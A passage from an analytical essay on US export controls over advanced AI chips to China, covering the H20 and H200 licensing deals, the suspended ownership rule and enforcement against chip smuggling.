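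She also argued in her letter that the withdrawal had undone the government's response to the TSMC case. In January 2025 BIS had told chip manufacturers to presume that any advanced chip they exported needed a licence, unless the customer passed certain checks. That instruction took effect only through the worldwide licence requirement in the diffusion rule, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, a manufacturer could again ship advanced chips to an unvetted middleman in a third country. Kessler had testified that month that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal. Warren replied that he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the licence requirement meant to catch such shipments. Her argument is stronger, because a manufacturer that Huawei has deceived does not know that its customer is a front.

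### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 controls. Its processing score is 2,368, about half the 4,800 threshold. But the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the much more powerful H100, and memory speed often matters more than processing power when a trained model answers questions. Warren and Hawley had asked Lutnick to restrict the chip for this reason.

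In April 2025, the day before Heid's hearing, the administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell H20 chips to China. In July the administration reversed course and promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Critics objected that the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications.

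On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20 and more than three times the 2023 threshold. BIS put the decision into a January 2026 rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume it sells to American customers. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

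Lutnick told the Senate in January 2025 that China must "stop using our tools to compete with us". In July he defended the H20 decision on television, saying the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The two positions are hard to reconcile, although Lutnick stressed that China would not get Nvidia's best products. The administration also argued that sales would pay for American research and deny Huawei a protected home market.

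Critics in both parties replied that China's main shortage was computing power and that the H200 would relieve it. In January 2026 the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to let Congress block such sales. Beijing's conduct gives the critics some support, because a government that controls chip purchases is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on American chips. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and at first held up the H200, so they could let in the chips that Chinese developers needed while steering other orders to Huawei.

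At a House hearing on 14 July 2026, officials confirmed for the first time that H200 chips had begun to reach China, according to Legis1.

### The ownership rule

Heid's "simple fix" became policy on 29 September 2025, the same month Trump withdrew Heid's nomination. BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. The change took effect immediately and covered thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons.

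Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its new rare earth controls for a year, and BIS suspended the ownership rule, which had been in force for six weeks, from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. The administration defended the exchange by pointing out that American carmakers and arms manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths.

This decision is the hardest to reconcile with the "No" that Kessler and Heid gave Warren. China had demanded the change, and BIS relaxed a control as part of a bargain with Xi. Kessler could reply that the president made the decision and that BIS took no company off the list itself. Lutnick had expected tariffs to give the controls more force. Instead, China answered American trade pressure with its own restrictions, and the administration gave up a control to have them lifted.

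### Enforcement and smuggling

BIS did impose some large penalties under Kessler. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC through South Korea, one of the largest settlements in the bureau's history. On the day Trump approved the H200, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China.

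These cases show that the government was pursuing smugglers, but also how much was getting through or almost getting through. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Trump officials feared a loophole had let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips. On 31 May, BIS had issued guidance on enforcing the licence requirement for buyers headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. According to Warren's letter, the guidance closed a gap the administration had opened by abandoning the diffusion rule.

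Kessler told the House in July 2026 that his enforcement staff were overburdened, and defended a request for $215 million more for BIS. Members of both parties complained that additions to the Entity List had stalled. The licensing side of the bureau still had no Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Abby Warren, Trump's new choice for the post, appeared before the Banking Committee on 23 July, 15 months after Heid did (*Opening Statement of Abby Warren*, 2026).
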